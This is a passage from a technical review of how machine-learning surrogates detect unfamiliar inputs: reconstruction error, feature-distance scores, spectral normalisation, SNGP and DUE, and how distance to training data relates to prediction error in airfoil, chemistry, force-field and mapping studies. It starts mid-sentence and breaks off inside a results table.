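The four-number code placed 46% of the same pictures inside the hull. The shortest code that passes validation may therefore leave out the numbers that would have shown the shift. An engineer could predict with the four-number code and use a longer one only for warnings, but this would cause more false alarms, because the share of validation codes outside the hull also rose steeply with code length.

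### The broken bound as an alarm

Chang and colleagues describe the broken bounds as "a feature not a bug", because the violations pointed to a fault in an earlier stage of the model. This is a fair argument during development. An ordinary test would have shown only that errors had risen from 0.01 to 0.2. From the violations, the team could tell that interpolation was an unlikely cause, and they then used the reconstructions to trace the fault to the encoder.

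After deployment, however, nobody notices a broken bound unless someone calculates the true value. For the in-hull airfoil with the unrecognisable reconstruction, a user would have seen only a prediction and a small bound.

The share of codes inside the hull, which can be measured without true values, fell from 98% to 46%. This drop is a clear sign that the airfoils had changed, but it does not identify which of the roughly 300 predictions inside the hull are wrong. To check a single picture, the engineer can compare its reconstruction with the original, as the team did by eye.

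### Reconstruction error as a check

Reconstruction error measures the difference between an input and its reconstruction, so a program can make this comparison for thousands of pictures. An engineer can set the threshold for this error at a percentile, as with the other warning scores.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Let D be the decoder, and choose g(z) = F(D(z)), the true ratio of the airfoil that the decoder draws from the code z. The encoder error is then the difference between the true ratios of the original and the reconstruction, so

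|F(y) − g(R(y))| = |F(y) − F(D(R(y)))| ≤ L · |y − D(R(y))|

where L is the Lipschitz constant of F. If the reconstruction is perfect, this encoder error is zero. (The training pictures also need good reconstructions, or their ratios will not quite fit this g.)

L is another unknown smoothness constant, and it may be very large, so small differences in the input can matter. If the ratio in the earlier example is t + 50s, a bend of 0.004 changes the ratio by 0.2, but the reconstruction is off by only 0.004 because it always has a straight tail.

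In the airfoil study, every autoencoder had a reconstruction error of about 0.0001 on the validation data. Chang and colleagues found that this error could not be used to choose the best code length, since it was just as low for the two-number code whose bounds had failed. If the error is the average squared difference per pixel, it is equivalent to getting fewer than two of the 16,384 pixels completely wrong. Most pixels in these pictures are background, which is easy to reconstruct, whereas lift and drag depend on the airfoil's outline.

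Reconstruction error can be large even when the prediction is accurate. If the ratio in the example depends only on t, a bent tail causes a reconstruction error but no prediction error. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (2026) describes this problem for classifiers. Much of the reconstruction error can come from information that the network discards when it extracts features, and the reconstruction error alone cannot separate this loss from real uncertainty about the prediction. Of the three inspected airfoils, the one with the most accurate prediction may be such a case, because its reconstruction was visibly wrong.

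An unfamiliar input can also have an unusually small reconstruction error if it is easier to reconstruct than a familiar one, for example because it contains less detail. In the *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a cosmology competition, an autoencoder check compares maps of the sky with the training maps and flags those with unusually small or unusually large reconstruction errors.

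A linear autoencoder projects each input onto a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that fits the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that such a model can reconstruct inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data. If all training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the model learns the entire line through them and reproduces the point (100, 100) without error. Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in small ReLU autoencoders, which become linear beyond the edge of their data. Autoencoders with sigmoid units did not do this far from the data, but some reconstructed points between two clusters of training data too well.

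Bouman and Heskes then trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They searched the latent space for codes whose decoded images the model could reproduce. One image, decoded from a point beyond the training codes, resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 on the training images.

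These images have almost no encoder error, because the code preserves nearly everything in them. The risk is interpolation error, since nobody knows the right output so far from the training codes. Measuring the reconstruction error therefore doesn't replace checking the distance to the training codes. A hull test on the codes could detect the image from beyond the training data, but not the mixture if its code lies between those of the two digits.

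Bouman and Heskes had to search for these failures, and found them only with some choices of digits and some random starting points. In some runs, the areas of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. They recommend that users run a similar search on their own autoencoders. A complete grid search is impractical for longer codes, so they suggest using optimisation to look for well-reconstructed images far from normal data.

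Real images can also go undetected. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) use the same three digits and describe how an autoencoder trained on them can reconstruct a 1 with little error but an 8 with a large error. They attribute the small error to the autoencoder learning to reproduce more than the familiar data. If those data lie on two crossing lines, for example, a linear model that reproduces both lines must also reproduce the entire plane through them. An autoencoder with too little capacity, however, reconstructs even familiar inputs badly.

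Their remedy adds small disturbances to familiar inputs during training, rewarding the model for returning the clean version and penalising it for reproducing the disturbed one. This improved detection on standard benchmarks, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training. An airfoil that differs in some other way could still go undetected.

The remedy can also make distances in the latent space less useful. Yamaç and colleagues predicted that as the model improves, it moves the representations of unfamiliar inputs towards those of familiar ones, and their experiments confirmed this. An unfamiliar airfoil could then have a large reconstruction error even though its code is close to the training codes, like the test picture that the encoder had placed among the wrong airfoils.

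Nobody has yet shown how well the reconstruction error would have worked in the airfoil study. Chang and colleagues report it only for the validation data, where the bounds rarely failed. An engineer could use their published code to calculate it for all 668 test pictures and check whether the violations inside the hull have larger reconstruction errors than the predictions whose bounds held.

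## Distance in feature space as a test for unfamiliar inputs

In the airfoil study, the encoder placed an unfamiliar shape among familiar ones, so the shape's distance from the training codes could not reveal the mistake. Many warning methods still rely on distances between features, because these distances take little compute and work with a network that is already trained. Such a distance can reveal a shift only if the encoder preserves something that changes with the shift. Most tests use image classifiers and measure whether a score can recognise pictures that belong to none of the classes the network was trained on.

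### Two standard scores

Let φ(x) be the features of an input x, usually taken from the last layer before the output. The Mahalanobis score measures how far φ(x) is from the centre of the nearest class. It needs the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely training features spread around their class centres in each direction. The score is

s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

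and a high value raises a flag. Like leverage, the score compares each deviation with the usual spread in its direction. If the variance is 1 along one feature and 0.01 along another, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score along the first feature and 25 along the second. A surrogate that predicts drag has no classes, so an engineer would use one centre for all the training features.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training feature:

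s_k(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)|

where x₍ₖ₎ is the training input whose features are k-th closest to those of x. With k above 1, a single stray training input can't make its surroundings look familiar. This score makes no assumption about the shape of a class, so it can detect the gap in the earlier ring example, which the Mahalanobis score would miss. In exchange, the user has to store all the training features, and the score treats every direction alike.

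The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this difference to the length of the feature vectors. The paper reports each network's miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones (known as FPR95). Its larger tests all used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network classified 87.1% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly but had a miss rate of 58.2% on a carefully cleaned set of unfamiliar images. Another classified fewer photographs correctly, 84.5%, but had a miss rate of only 31.3%.

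In the network with the high miss rate, the length of the feature vectors varied far more than the Gaussian model behind the score allows. Images with short vectors got low scores whether they were familiar or not. A plain black image, for example, often activates a network only weakly, so its feature vector is short and it can be misclassified as familiar.

Müller and Hein address this by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the score. This lowered that network's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The average miss rate was 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour score, which already used vectors of equal length, and 52.7% for the network's highest class probability. The best network in the comparison still missed 17.7% of the unfamiliar images.

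### Feature collapse

Rescaling the features can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. Training a classifier rewards only features that separate the known classes. The network can therefore give nearly the same features to two inputs that differ only in ways that don't help with this task, an effect called feature collapse.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrate feature collapse with two clusters of points on a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line. A point far from both clusters then overlapped the training data in feature space, so it would count as familiar under any distance-based score.

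They also found that deep kernel learning, which trains an encoder together with a Gaussian process that uses its features, encourages collapse. Its training objective includes a penalty that grows with log det(K + λI), where K is the matrix of kernel values between training features and λ is the noise variance. For two training points with kernel value κ and λ = 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − κ². It is 1.02 if the features are far apart (κ = 0) and 0.02 if they coincide (κ = 1), so moving features together lowers the penalty, as long as the model can still fit the outputs. The penalty only covers training points, but unfamiliar inputs pass through the same encoder, so their features can be squeezed together too.

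Collapse may be worst in the narrow data sets that engineers and doctors tend to have. If every training picture is an X-ray, recognising that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that under idealised training, which keeps as little information as the task permits, the features retain nothing about the kind of picture. The proof assumes that the properties identifying the kind of picture are independent of those identifying the class. Real training discards less information, and in their experiments the features of networks trained on one kind of picture still separated most other kinds from the training data.

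### Limits on stretching and shrinking

One repair is to restrict the encoder so that inputs that are far apart keep distant features. Formally, there should be two positive constants such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ · |x − x′| ≤ |φ(x) − φ(x′)| ≤ L₂ · |x − x′|

The upper constant L₂ is an ordinary Lipschitz constant, which keeps a little noise in the input from moving the features far. Only the lower constant L₁ prevents collapse.

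Spectral normalisation controls the upper limit. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Whenever the norm exceeds a chosen threshold c, the method multiplies W by c divided by the norm.

Keeping a layer's spectral norm at or below c does not prevent the layer from shrinking distances. For example, a layer that keeps the first of two numbers and replaces the second with zero has a spectral norm of 1, so it satisfies the bound for c = 1. But it maps (0, 0) and (0, 100) to the same point.

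The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is the learned part. If g changes by at most a times the distance between two inputs, the triangle inequality gives

|x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)| ≥ |x − x′| − |g(x) − g(x′)| ≥ (1 − a) · |x − x′|

So if a is below 1, the block can't map two different inputs to the same point. Spectral normalisation is still needed to keep a small. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the same roles for the block structure and spectral normalisation, and warns that users must tune the limit on a carefully to balance accuracy against distance awareness.

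With m consecutive blocks, the constants become (1 − a)ᵐ and (1 + a)ᵐ. For ten blocks with a = 0.5, two inputs at a distance of 1 can end up between 0.001 and 58 apart. The lower bound prevents distinct inputs from collapsing to the same point, but a distance that has shrunk a thousandfold is unlikely to trigger a flag.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) states the result for a ≤ 1. At a = 1, however, the lower constant is zero and the guarantee disappears. For example, g(x) = −x has a = 1, and the block then sends every input to zero. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) correctly requires a < 1.

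Practical networks rarely satisfy the proof's conditions. The proof requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, but an image encoder usually reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred features. Liu, Padhy and colleagues acknowledge that strictly preserving distances is therefore impossible. They also consider it undesirable because a very tight limit pushes the network towards copying its input, so they recommend a looser one.

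The experiments in *probly* (2026) set the spectral norm limit to 6.0, which is far too high for the proof to give any lower bound on distances. Liu and colleagues noted in 2020 that a limit below 1 is sufficient but not necessary, so such a network may still preserve distances, but the engineer has to measure whether it does.

Other layers can also undo the upper limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers, which rescale features during training, had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in the trained networks they examined. They extended spectral normalisation to these layers.

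Some methods get the lower limit in another way, or assume it. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) includes a version that appends the raw input to the features, so two inputs can never be closer in feature space than they were originally. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) limits stretching only in the final layers and assumes that the pretrained image network beneath them has not collapsed.

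All of these methods preserve distances between raw inputs, but those distances may have little relation to the quantity being predicted. For example, moving an airfoil a few pixels sideways in an image changes many pixel values but not its lift, while a small change to its outline may affect the lift a great deal.

### SNGP, DUE and DDU

A distance-preserving encoder still needs an output layer that uses distance. Liu, Padhy and colleagues illustrate this with two crescent-shaped classes of points. The network stayed confident far from the data with spectral normalisation alone, and also with a Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained encoder. Its confidence there fell only when they combined spectral normalisation with the Gaussian process.

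That combination is SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. To keep the cost down, it approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features. These are cosines of random combinations of the encoder's features, which the model collects in a vector ψ(x). For regression with noise variance σ², the uncertainty of the prediction, as a variance, is

ψ(x)ᵀ (τI + Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ)ψ(xᵢ)ᵀ/σ²)⁻¹ ψ(x)

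where the sum (written Σᵢ) runs over the training inputs and τ is a positive constant.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that, with enough training data, this approximation's uncertainty shrinks towards zero even in regions without data. The matrix in brackets has a fixed size, and every training input adds to it, so it eventually becomes large in every direction. In their one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty inside a gap in the data was very high with 1,000 training points, but no higher than elsewhere with a million.

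Their own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), also combines residual connections with spectral normalisation, but it summarises the training data with a small set of representative points in feature space. The uncertainty then stays high in the gap. DUE needed only ten points for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. According to Ataei and colleagues, its uncertainty estimates can be poor if the points are too few or leave parts of the feature space uncovered.

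Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps an ordinary classifier's output layer. It trains the encoder with spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all of these distributions. DDU is similar to the Mahalanobis score and also depends on each class's features being roughly Gaussian.

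In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 could recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, with and without the distance constraint. One deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. A second method, which became DUE, scored 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. But the constrained and unconstrained encoders were different kinds of network, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the constraint.

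### A controlled test

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested spectral normalisation separately in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets but generated the outcomes from known families of functions, so they could calculate how uncertain each prediction should be. They then trained eight kinds of neural-network method, each in three versions: plain, with spectral normalisation, and with strong weight decay, a conventional way of keeping weights small.

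Distance preservation was measured as the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances for the closest quarter of input pairs. Spectral normalisation raised this correlation in all eight methods, by 0.21 on average, while weight decay barely changed it. Deeper networks preserved distances less well, which is expected if each extra block can shrink distances further.

Better preservation improved the uncertainty estimates of only some methods. For the four that calculate uncertainty from a single network's features, the rank correlation between the estimates and the correct uncertainty rose by about 0.1. The improvement was larger where preservation had improved more in only two of these, so the gains in the other two probably had another cause. Spectral normalisation also more than halved the squared prediction error of all four. Methods that rely on disagreement between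 several networks did not improve, and one method that samples many variants of a single network got worse.

The team also tested a real shift by training models on white wines, described by 11 chemical measurements, and scoring both new white wines and red ones. The Mahalanobis distance between the raw measurements separated the colours with an AUROC of 0.982. A regression version of SNGP reached 0.976, so the network did not improve on the simple distance.

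They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the centre of the training data. SNGP's AUROC dropped to 0.547, while an ensemble of ten networks, which uses no distances, reached 0.666. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours reached 0.954, so the measurements contained enough information to tell the colours apart. The selected red wines had unusual combinations of values, such as less sulphur dioxide with higher acidity, but were not unusually far from the centre of the training data.

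This doesn't mean SNGP should have reached 0.954. Where the team could calculate the correct uncertainty exactly, that uncertainty separated the colours with an AUROC of only 0.643. A red wine can be easy to recognise without being much harder to predict. The matched comparison also used an average of only 134 wines of each colour.

### Differences the features do not show

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better distance formula will not solve the problem, because distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and a classifier trained only on known classes need not give unusual features to inputs from other classes. When they trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC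 of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

They used four ImageNet networks to estimate how much of the error any feature-based score could avoid. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features and tested it on new examples of each. A real warning system can't be trained this way, because its designers don't know the shift in advance. On the harder sets, even these classifiers could not fully separate the two groups.

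The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is missing from the features or hard to extract, but it doesn't establish an exact limit. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong because their classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If the familiar features form a ring and the unfamiliar ones lie at its centre, no flat boundary separates them, but a nearest-neighbour score easily does.

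Their other experiment tested the effect of removing irrelevant features. A feature space has hundreds of directions, and a given shift may show in only a few of them, so the rest add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar features together to find the directions along which the data vary most, then kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its best result. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

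An engineer can't choose directions this way without examples of the coming shift, and directions chosen for one shift don't carry over to another. The 32 directions that helped most with one set of unfamiliar images made the score worse on two others, photographs of textures and of wild species.

Error falls slowly as networks get larger. Even with the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, which was pretrained on an internet-scale collection of images, their linear classifier had an error of more than 5% on the hardest set.

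A closer Gaussian fit doesn't always improve detection either. Li and colleagues deliberately made the covariance of one network's features less accurate by moving it towards equal spread in all directions, and detection improved steadily. Müller and Hein, by contrast, improved both the fit and detection by equalising vector lengths, but their remedy made the average miss rate worse for three of 44 networks. One of those three was a ResNet-50, the same architecture that Li and colleagues used, so whether a closer fit helps seems to depend on the network.

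### Language models

We can compute the same scores for a language model by using its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for a text, as features. Liu, Padhy and colleagues built a version of SNGP on BERT, an early language model, and tested it on language-understanding tasks. They report that across their image and language tests, SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs better than other single-network methods.

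Li and colleagues also include a language example, but it tests output confidence instead of distance. They used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar data set and more than 92% from another. The first unfamiliar data set poses the same task as the training data, so BART may have judged many of its pairs correctly, in which case flagging them would have caused false alarms. The result doesn't show how well distances between BART's hidden states would have worked.

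### Near and far shifts

Distance scores have detected far shifts, where the inputs look obviously different, better than near shifts, such as a new class of the same kind of picture. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of shift on ten narrow data sets, including satellite images, tissue samples and playing cards. For each data set, they trained on two thirds of the classes, then used the held-out classes as a near shift and entirely different kinds of picture, such as handwritten digits, as a far shift.

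The table gives average AUROCs for the nearest-neighbour score. The specialised network had learned the classes in the narrow data set. The general network had been pretrained on a broad range of images and received no further training.

| Features used | Far shift | Near shift |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 0.911 | 0.761 |
| General network | 0.996 | 0.651 |
| General network first, then specialised | 0.992 | 0.758 |

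The combined method flags any picture whose distance in the general network's features exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances, with k = 50. The specialised network then checks the rest. The combined method keeps most of each network's advantage but still performs poorly on near shifts.

Outliers in the training data can set the threshold too high. Yang and colleagues excluded an eleventh data set, of rocks, from these averages because its unusual pictures, such as one of a marble countertop, raised the threshold so much that many unfamiliar images passed.

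Using several layers can also help, since early layers retain textures that later ones discard. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) combined features from an early and a late layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, scaled the vectors to equal length and computed Mahalanobis distances. The average AUROC over three shifts was 0.948, compared with 0.897 for the nearest-neighbour score. Training the network to pull each class into a tighter cluster improved its accuracy but lowered the AUROC to 0.937. The comparison favours Ray's method because Ray trained its final stage on pictures of house numbers, which were also one of the three test shifts.

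It is hard to tell in advance whether a shift will be near or far for a given network. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat photographs of wild species as a near shift from ImageNet and photographs of textures as a far one. On their network, the nearest-neighbour score did worse on the species, as expected. But on three newer networks that Müller and Hein tested, the same score did worse on the textures, missing 33% to 44% of them and only 7% to 10% of the species photographs.

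Before relying on feature distance, an engineer therefore has to test it on the network in use, with shifts like those expected in service. For the airfoil surrogate, that would mean holding out whole families of airfoils. This would be a harder test than handwritten digits, because new airfoils are drawn in the same way as the old ones and differ only in shape, which makes them more like the near shifts on which these scores do worst.

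## How well distance to training data predicts error

Recognising an unfamiliar airfoil helps an engineer only if the surrogate is more likely to be wrong about it. Chemists have studied the link between error and distance from the training data for more than twenty years, because they predict the properties of molecules that nobody has made yet. People who make environmental maps face the same problem wherever they have no field samples. In most of their tests, the average error rises with distance, but individual errors vary widely, and a few tests showed no relationship.

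### Why distance and error can disagree

A prediction can be accurate far from the training data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts a constant value beyond its last training point. Suppose that value is 1, and the true function falls from 1 to 0.5 and then returns to 1. As the distance from the training data grows, the error rises to 0.5 and then returns to zero. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) gives a similar example but still advises treating such predictions as highly uncertain, because nobody can know in advance that the function will return to the predicted value.

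A prediction can also be wrong for an input very close to the training data. Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with very different effects an activity cliff. One extra methyl group can stop a drug from fitting into its target protein and make it a hundred times weaker. A model trained on only one of the two molecules will probably predict nearly the same strength for the other. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) cites a series of studies in which models were least accurate at such cliffs, and notes that the usual tests hide this by averaging the error over all molecules.

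Chemists often measure how far apart two molecules are by comparing their fingerprints, which are lists of the small fragments each molecule contains. A common similarity score divides the number of fragments the two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them, so 18 shared fragments out of 20 give 0.9. According to *Review of the state of science*, a 2022 review of toxicity models for pesticides, such scores often overlook subtle differences between very similar structures.

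Irrelevant input variables can also hide differences in the relevant ones. Suppose a car's drag depends on only one of 100 input variables, and all of them vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The squared difference between two random values of a variable averages 1/6, so two cars that agree on the relevant variable are typically √(99/6) ≈ 4.06 apart. If they differ on it by 1, the maximum, they are typically √(99/6 + 1) ≈ 4.18 apart, only 3% more.

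Even if every input matters, distances between points become more alike as the number of inputs grows. Two random points in a cube with sides of length 1 are typically about √(d/6) apart, where d is the number of inputs, and the standard deviation stays near 0.24 for any d. The standard deviation is therefore about half the typical distance with two inputs but only 6% of it with 100. With 1,000 training points and 100 inputs, the nearest training point is roughly 3.4 from a new random point and the farthest is roughly 4.8, so even the nearest is not very similar to the new point. Real inputs usually depend on each other, which weakens this effect.

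Finally, concept shift can change the right answer without changing the inputs. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes how this can happen on a map when the model lacks an important variable. For example, if a model uses only climate, the distance between a thinned forest and an untouched one in the same climate would be zero, although they hold very different amounts of wood.

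### Molecules and materials

In 2004, Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues at the drug company Merck published an early test, *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*. Using 20 of the company's own sets of activity measurements, they repeatedly held molecules out of training and predicted their activity. Errors were smallest for the molecules that were most similar to their nearest training molecule, or that had the most training molecules above a chosen similarity.

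Later tests gave mixed results. *CAESAR models for developmental toxicity* (2010) reports results for 58 test chemicals. The average similarity to the three most similar chemicals was 0.829 for the 49 correct predictions and 0.717 for the nine wrong ones. If the similarity scores in both groups were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.86, though nine errors are too few for a precise figure. The similarity score also counted other test chemicals as neighbours, so it did not measure distance to the training data alone.

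*Cytochrome P450 site of metabolism prediction from 2D topological fingerprints* (2014) tests models that predict where on a molecule an enzyme will act. It compares their results on a random test set with those on the half of that set least similar to the training data. For the enzyme 2C9, one model's success rate with two guesses was 78% on the whole set and 85% on the dissimilar half. For the enzyme 3A4, the same model's rate fell from 76% to 67%.

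Slides from 2006 by VCCLAB, an online chemistry laboratory, report no relationship between error and distance for a model of how toxic 384 aromatic compounds are to a single-celled organism. The model was a linear formula with two variables. If the true relation is also nearly linear over the whole range, a distant molecule is no harder to predict than a close one.

Janet and colleagues proposed in 2019 to measure distance in a neural network's latent space instead, as Meyer and Pebesma recount. The network has learned its features for the prediction task, so variables that don't affect the outcome should count for less. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) supports this idea with a comparison that sorted held-out molecules by their distance to the nearest training molecule and tracked how the error accumulated.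 The model's latent distance was the most useful, while distances between fingerprints helped only modestly. However, fingerprint distances are available before anyone trains a model, and they don't depend on an encoder that might misplace the molecule.

The size of the effect also depends on the amount of training data. *QT-Net* (2026) reports that error rose with distance in every version of its model of atomic and molecular properties. Molecules with rare kinds of atoms had errors 1.3 to 1.4 times as large as those of other molecules when the model had 160 training molecules, and 1.8 to 1.9 times as large with the full training set. More data probably helped the common molecules most. An engineer who measured this ratio on a small training set would therefore underestimate it for a larger one.

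Distance can also show where a model's error estimates become less reliable. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) describes a search for materials with an unusual work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. The researchers measured distance by how sparse the training data was around each material. At larger distances, the predictions were less accurate and the error bars matched the actual errors less closely.

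Chemists call the region where they trust a model its applicability domain. The software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) has 11 ways to define one, including nearest-neighbour distance, leverage and the convex hull.

### Simulations of atoms

A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each of them. A simulation uses these forces to move the atoms over millions of steps, so one bad prediction can spoil the rest of the simulation. Users therefore want a warning at any step where the prediction may be bad.

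Many force fields calculate energy as a weighted sum of m features that describe an atom's surroundings. For these models, the usual warning is the extrapolation grade. A program first selects m training environments whose feature vectors a₁, …, a_m span the largest possible volume. It then writes the features b of a new environment as

b = c₁a₁ + … + c_m a_m

where the coefficients can be negative. The grade is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Replacing a_j with b would multiply the volume by |c_j|, so a grade above 1 means that the new environment goes beyond the training data. Above a chosen limit, the program stops the simulation or runs an exact calculation.

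With two features and the selected environments (1, 0) and (0, 1), the environment (3, 0.5) is 3 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, so its grade is 3. If the true energy, like the predicted energy, is a weighted sum of the features, then so is the error. Errors of at most 0.01 at the two selected environments then limit the error at the new one to 3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035. However, real energies are not exact weighted sums of the features, and the grade does not account for the difference. Like leverage, the grade also misses gaps in the training data. An environment whose features are all zero has a grade of 0, however far away the training environments are.

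Another common warning sign is ensemble spread, the disagreement among several models. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, tested it on a simple curve before applying it to the masses of atomic nuclei. They took 100 points of the function x² between 0 and 1, trained 100 networks on different random subsets, and drew a band around the middle 68% of the predictions. The true curve stayed inside the band only up to about x = 1.25. Beyond that the band kept widening, but the error grew faster. Like the ReLU network in the earlier x² example, the networks all continued in nearly straight lines, so they shared most of their error, and their disagreement could not reveal the shared part.

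In a larger test that used distance, *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials* (October 2026) compares nine universal force fields, which are meant for most of the chemical elements, on the same 7,599 structures. The researchers measured the distance from each atom's environment to the most similar reference environment around an atom of the same element, then took the 95th percentile of these distances for each structure. In the quarter of structures with the largest distances, the median force error was 1.59 to 2.49 times as large as in the quarter with the smallest, depending on the model. For stress, the ratio was 2.32 to 3.94.

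Errors in formation energy followed the distance less consistently. Forces and stresses depend on the slope of the energy, and a model can get the energy about right while getting its slope wrong. The same distance measure can therefore predict error well for one output of a model and poorly for another.

### The area of applicability of a map

Ecologists often measure something at a few hundred places, train a model on climate and satellite data, and predict the rest of a continent. The journal version of *Predicting into unknown space?*, by Meyer and Pebesma (2021), proposes a test that marks where such a map can be trusted. It calculates a dissimilarity index for each place:

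1. Rescale every variable by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance to the model, for instance the increase in squared error after shuffling that variable's values.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training point.
4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

The index is 0 when a place has the same values as a training point, and above 1 when the place is farther from its nearest training point than two training points are from each other on average. The second step reduces the problem of irrelevant variables.

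The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. For every training point, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index using only points in other folds. They discard outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile, and take the largest remaining value as the threshold. If the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, they discard everything above 0.7. Places at or below the threshold form the area of applicability. The average cross-validation error should apply there because cross-validation tested the model at similar distances, but single errors can be much larger.

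The test of the method used 972 simulated maps of Europe, 19 climate variables, 25 to 100 random sample points and a random forest. Inside the area, the true error agreed on average with the cross-validation error. Outside, it was considerably larger. On one map examined closely, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The disagreement among the forest's trees had a quite different pattern from the error.

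The index had an advantage in these simulations because the outcome depended on climate alone and had no noise. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship when the variables explain the outcome poorly, because most of the error would have nothing to do with missing data. They also note that taking the logarithm of an input would hardly affect a random forest but strongly affect the distances.

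The index does not separate two places that are equally far from their nearest training point, even when one has a single neighbour and the other has dozens. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment*, therefore count the training points within the threshold distance. In their simulations, the error tended to fall as this count rose. In the same study, the cross-validation error for 100 random sample points was 0.05, but the true error over the map was 0.10.

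A test on real soil data gave a less consistent result. OSGeo's *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* reports preliminary findings that a high index often coincided with badly fitting prediction intervals for soil carbon in Estonia, but not for all soil and land cover types.

### Image classifiers and robots

A classifier's confidence already gives some warning of error, so distance to the training data is useful only if it adds to that warning. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, using 77 shifted test sets for each network. Seventy-five contained photographs with artificial damage, such as blur or noise, at five strengths. The other two contained unusually difficult photographs and artistic renditions such as drawings. Within each set, Shin and Kim measured how well a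 score separated wrong predictions from correct ones. The table gives the average AUROC for three of their five main networks.

| Network | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance | Confidence | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.494 | 0.423 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
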